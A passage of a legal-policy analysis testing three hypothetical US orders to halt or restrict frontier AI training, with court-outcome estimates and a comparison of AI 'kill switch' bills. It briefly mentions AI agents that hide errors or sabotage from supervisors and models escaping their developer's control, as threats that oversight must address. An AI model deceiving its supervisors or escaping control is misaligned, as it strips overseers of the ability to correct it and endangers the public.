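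A 90-day order could expire before an appeals court rules on it. For example, an order signed on January 4, 2027 would expire on April 4. The developer might sue on January 6 and win an injunction on January 29, a little faster than Anthropic did. If an appeals court stayed the injunction on February 5, agreed to hear the case quickly, and then kept the D.C. Circuit's pace in Anthropic's case, it would hear argument in mid-March and rule in late July, 16 weeks after the order expired. The developer would have trained its model for only 7 of the 90 days.

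The Supreme Court could move faster. In 1952 it took the steel case before the appeals court had ruled, and decided it 34 days after Judge Pine's decision. In *TikTok v. Garland* it ruled 32 days after the company asked it to intervene, two days before the ban was due to begin. If it took the January case on February 5 and moved as quickly as it did in *TikTok*, it would rule around March 9, with 26 days of the halt left.

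## Three draft orders tested step by step

The three orders below are hypothetical. In each, the president acts in early 2027, after government testers warn that AI agents at several American laboratories do most of the research on their own successors, with little human checking. The percentages are subjective estimates based on how courts treated comparable orders, and a different judge or new evidence could easily change them by 20 points.

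### Order A: a 90-day halt on large training runs

Order A declares an emergency over foreign efforts to steal automated AI research. It takes effect immediately and, for 90 days, forbids anyone in the United States to start or continue a training run above 10²⁶ operations. It cites IEEPA and the president's constitutional powers, and directs the commerce secretary to enforce the ban.

Government lawyers would begin with the word "prohibit" in IEEPA, which the tariff ruling did not address. They would then list every foreigner with a legal claim on American data centres, chips or weights. For training runs with no such foreign claim, they would rely on the Constitution, since the steel case left open whether a president may act briefly against a grave danger when Congress is silent.

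The testers' warning does little to support that fallback, because it describes a trend and does not identify a model likely to hurt anyone next week. A judge would ask why Congress could not vote on the matter during the 90 days.

The best plaintiff is a developer that owns its chips, trains in its own building and hasn't promised its weights to anyone abroad. It would sue the commerce secretary in its home district, which for Anthropic or OpenAI is San Francisco, where the more flexible injunction test applies. Its main argument would be that IEEPA covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest, and that its training run involves no such property. It could add the major questions doctrine, which six justices would probably apply to a domestic ban. Other developers should join the suit, because after *CASA* an injunction may protect only the companies that sued.

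The phrase "anyone in the United States" is the weakest part of the order. IEEPA might support a ban on runs that use foreign-owned computers, but with this wording the government has to defend a ban on every run.

A district judge would probably suspend Order A for the plaintiffs (about a 70% chance), most likely between day 20 and day 45. The plaintiffs have a lower chance, perhaps 45%, of resuming training for a useful part of the 90 days, because higher courts kept both the steel seizure and the tariffs in force during the appeals.

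### Order B: a licence for foreign staff and users

Order B is an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department to one developer about its unreleased model. The developer needs a licence before any foreign national may "work on or use" the model. The letter cites ECRA, the military-intelligence rule and the section on emerging technology, as the June letter to Anthropic did. It gives no reasons and has no end date.

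A judge should treat "work on" and "use" separately. Showing a foreign engineer the training code is an ordinary deemed export. Commerce's opinions on remote software count against treating a customer's questions as a deemed export, so a challenge to the order should focus on "use".

The developer could still lose the argument over that word. ECRA rules out an APA claim and leaves only an ultra vires claim, which is much harder to win. The best argument for that claim is that the government never formally identified the technology before controlling it. Commerce could avoid this argument by invoking only the military-intelligence rule, and the developer would then have to rely on that rule's limit to "specific exports".

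Constitutional claims may be more useful. The letter names one company and gives no reasons, so the developer could ask for the evidence and a chance to answer it. If a rival with an equally capable model received no letter, that would support a retaliation claim.

The developer should sue in its home district, where the D.C. Circuit's 2022 rulings on ECRA do not bind the judge. An engineer on a work visa who is shut out of her job would make a good second plaintiff, because her injury is concrete and the government would find it harder to dismiss as a contained financial risk to a rich company.

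The chance of an early suspension is about 15% for the restriction on staff and 35% for the restriction on users. A ruling would most likely come four to eight weeks after the letter. Internal emails showing a wish to punish the company could raise both figures above 50%. But the developer might never sue. Anthropic did not sue over the June order, which the government withdrew on day 18, so a negotiated end is more likely than a ruling.

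### Order C: test results, access and safety work

Order C assumes that Congress has renewed the DPA's main powers unchanged. It covers five developers and gives each 14 days to comply. Each must hand over its existing tests of how well its models can do AI research, and give government testers a copy of its newest model, including the weights. Each must also accept a paid priority contract to develop ways of catching AI agents that hide errors or sabotage from their human supervisors.

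The demand for test results would probably survive, because it resembles the industry surveys that Commerce has long carried out under the Act. As of 2024, Commerce had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues. They did not find the objection that the Act concerns production, not restriction, persuasive against President Biden's reporting rule. The objection would be much stronger against a halt, which would restrict research in a way that answering a questionnaire does not.

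The demand for the weights is the weakest clause. The government could argue that weights are literally information. The developer would answer that a power to ask what a company makes does not let officials take the product without paying for it. The developer could also easily show irreparable harm. A judge might let the developer keep the weights and have testers question the model on the company's own servers while the case continues.

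The safety contract falls between these. The government would pay, and the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But a developer that does this research only for itself could argue that it does not sell the service.

A developer would sue the Commerce Department under the APA, again in its home district. The chance that a judge suspends the demand for test results is about 10%. The chance is about 60% for the clause about weights, probably through a temporary order before the 14 days run out, and about 30% for the safety contract, in three to six weeks. However, a developer might challenge only the clause about weights, because few companies would want to be known for going to court to avoid a safety test.

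### What better drafting can and cannot fix

The table shows how narrower wording could change the estimates. Each figure is a subjective estimate of the chance that a district judge suspends that part of the order before a final ruling.

| Part of the order | As drafted | Narrower version | Chance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: halt on training | 70% | Only runs using computers or weights on which a foreigner has a direct legal claim | 35% |
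| B: foreign staff | 15% | Only citizens of the countries in the military-intelligence rule, with evidence of spying | 10% |
| B: foreign users | 35% | Only accounts that Commerce can link to a foreign military intelligence service | 15% |
| C: copy of the weights | 60% | Paid testing on the developer's own servers | 25% |
| C: safety contract | 30% | A service the developer already sells | 15% |

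The new version of Order A is much more likely to survive a court challenge, but it would let most large training runs continue, including those that prompted the warning. Redrafting can't add a power that the statute doesn't grant. If a test showed a risk of harm within days, a president who wanted to stop automated research could instead halt one run for 14 days and ask Congress for a vote. That order would rest on the Constitution alone and would have perhaps an even chance of staying in force until it expired.

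Written findings strengthen every order, especially if officials wrote them before any dispute with the company. They should name the model, the test and the dangerous ability, and explain why a milder step would not work. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw, restricted access for a serious one, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. A judge who saw that officials had considered milder steps would have less reason to find a halt order arbitrary.

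An end date matters most for Order B, because if the letter lasts "until further notice", Commerce never has to review the evidence again. An end date adds less to Order A, which already has one. Cutting the halt to 30 days would probably let it expire before any appeal, but a judge who suspected this was the purpose might rule faster.

Notice is harder to get right. A week's warning would answer much of the due process objection, but it would also let a developer rush to finish its run or send the weights abroad. The order could immediately ban copying the weights and delay the halt for seven days. That would give the developer time to respond and reach a judge while still protecting the weights, which are the government's main concern.

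Order C treats its five developers equally, but under Order B only one company received a letter, which could suggest retaliation. Commerce could instead apply the same published test of research ability to every developer and write to all those whose models pass it. Retaliation would then be difficult to prove, though a wider order looks more like a major question.

A hearing within a week, before an official who did not help write the order, would reduce the risk of a mistake. It would also give a judge a reason to refuse a restraining order and wait for the result. But the government would reveal some of its evidence at the hearing, which the developer could then use in court.

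Each order should also state that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in effect. Without that sentence, a court that objects to the word "use" could strike down all of Order B.

### The bills that would supply a power

Congress could settle most of the argument about what the president may do. Five proposals would let the government stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act. The fifth is a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October.

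| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House; the sponsor has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | The developer has no approval to release the model | Introduced in the Senate |
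| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | The system could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce proves its case to the judge | Leaked; Anthropic has promised changes |

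None is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the July bill, H.R. 9925, waiting in committee. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The proposals have some support in both parties. The Kill Switch Act has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, the SAFE draft has one Republican backer, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill with a blocking power in September.

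#### How a FRONTIER Act order would run

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, sets out the procedure in the most detail. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. It would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent.

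The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the department would have to disclose all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

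These rules would make a developer wait longer for a judge than it does now. No court could review a provisional order until the final one replaced it, unless the company claimed that the Act itself, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A company could stay idle for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, by which time courts today would probably have ruled on an injunction. It is unclear whether a company could immediately challenge a particular order as punishment for its speech. A court would probably look for a way to hear that claim, since judges are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims.

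In return, the developer would gain protection from other emergency powers. The section would be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other executive restriction imposed on that ground would be unenforceable.

Order A would then be hard to defend, because Congress would have refused the power, which puts the president in the weakest position under *Youngstown*. He could avoid the exclusivity rule by saying that the danger was not imminent, but that would ruin his claim to an inherent emergency power. The new power would not easily replace Order A either. Each order under it must name a developer and its models, so an industry-wide halt would need a separate order for every company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic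 risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Helping to make a biological weapon and escaping the developer's control are both listed. Automating research does not qualify by itself, so Commerce would need evidence that it was likely to lead to one of the listed incidents.

For Order B, the Act would let Commerce restrict particular groups of users without proving that an answer is an export. Commerce might also keep using export controls if its reason was ordinary espionage. The Act would help Order C less. It would make the largest developers open their systems to licensed private assessors, and Commerce could see the assessors' full reports. It would not make a company do assigned research, although the secretary could come close by requiring specified safeguards before a halt ends.

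#### The other proposals

The SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the warning behind these orders. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies. The secretary's power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

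The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but a release licence would not necessarily stop a laboratory from using an unreleased model in its research. The Kill Switch Act mainly concerns existing systems. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

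Hashim and colleagues do not describe the standard of proof, the time limits or the court review in the SAFE and MONITOR bills. A developer's lawyer should read those clauses first, in these bills and in the Kill Switch Act. If a bill had no clause on court review, the APA would normally let a company challenge a department's final order.

Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to go to court before it could stop a model, whereas today the government acts and the developer has to sue. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking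 the model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

### Broad emergency power or early review

One argument for a broad power is that a delayed order could do more lasting harm than a needless one. A developer that stops for six weeks without good reason loses money and perhaps its lead. If officials wait six weeks for a judge while a model is escaping its developer's control, the result may be irreversible. Officials may also hold secret evidence, and Congress cannot list every danger in advance. For instance, the FRONTIER Act's definition might not cover the development that alarmed the testers in these examples.

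The case for tight review rests on what officials have already done with less power. Rasser notes that the June shutdown followed a private report from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary, with no independent check and no public record. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. But it warns that a president who controls releases in secret could give his own party early access before an election, or hold back a rival of a company his family had invested in. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

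Both concerns are serious, but they conflict less than the bills suggest. The need for speed justifies letting Commerce act before a judge rules, but not barring judicial review for 45 days. Judge Lin ruled on Anthropic's injunction 17 days after the company sued, with a long factual record, so Congress could reasonably let a halt begin at once and end after about three weeks unless a court extends it. The court should weigh the danger of lifting the order as well as the harm of keeping it in place.

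Such a deadline would work only if the government could produce evidence in time. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review that would check one specific claim against earlier tests of the same model, followed by a full written decision within 30 days. The center that would do this work had about 30 staff in July.
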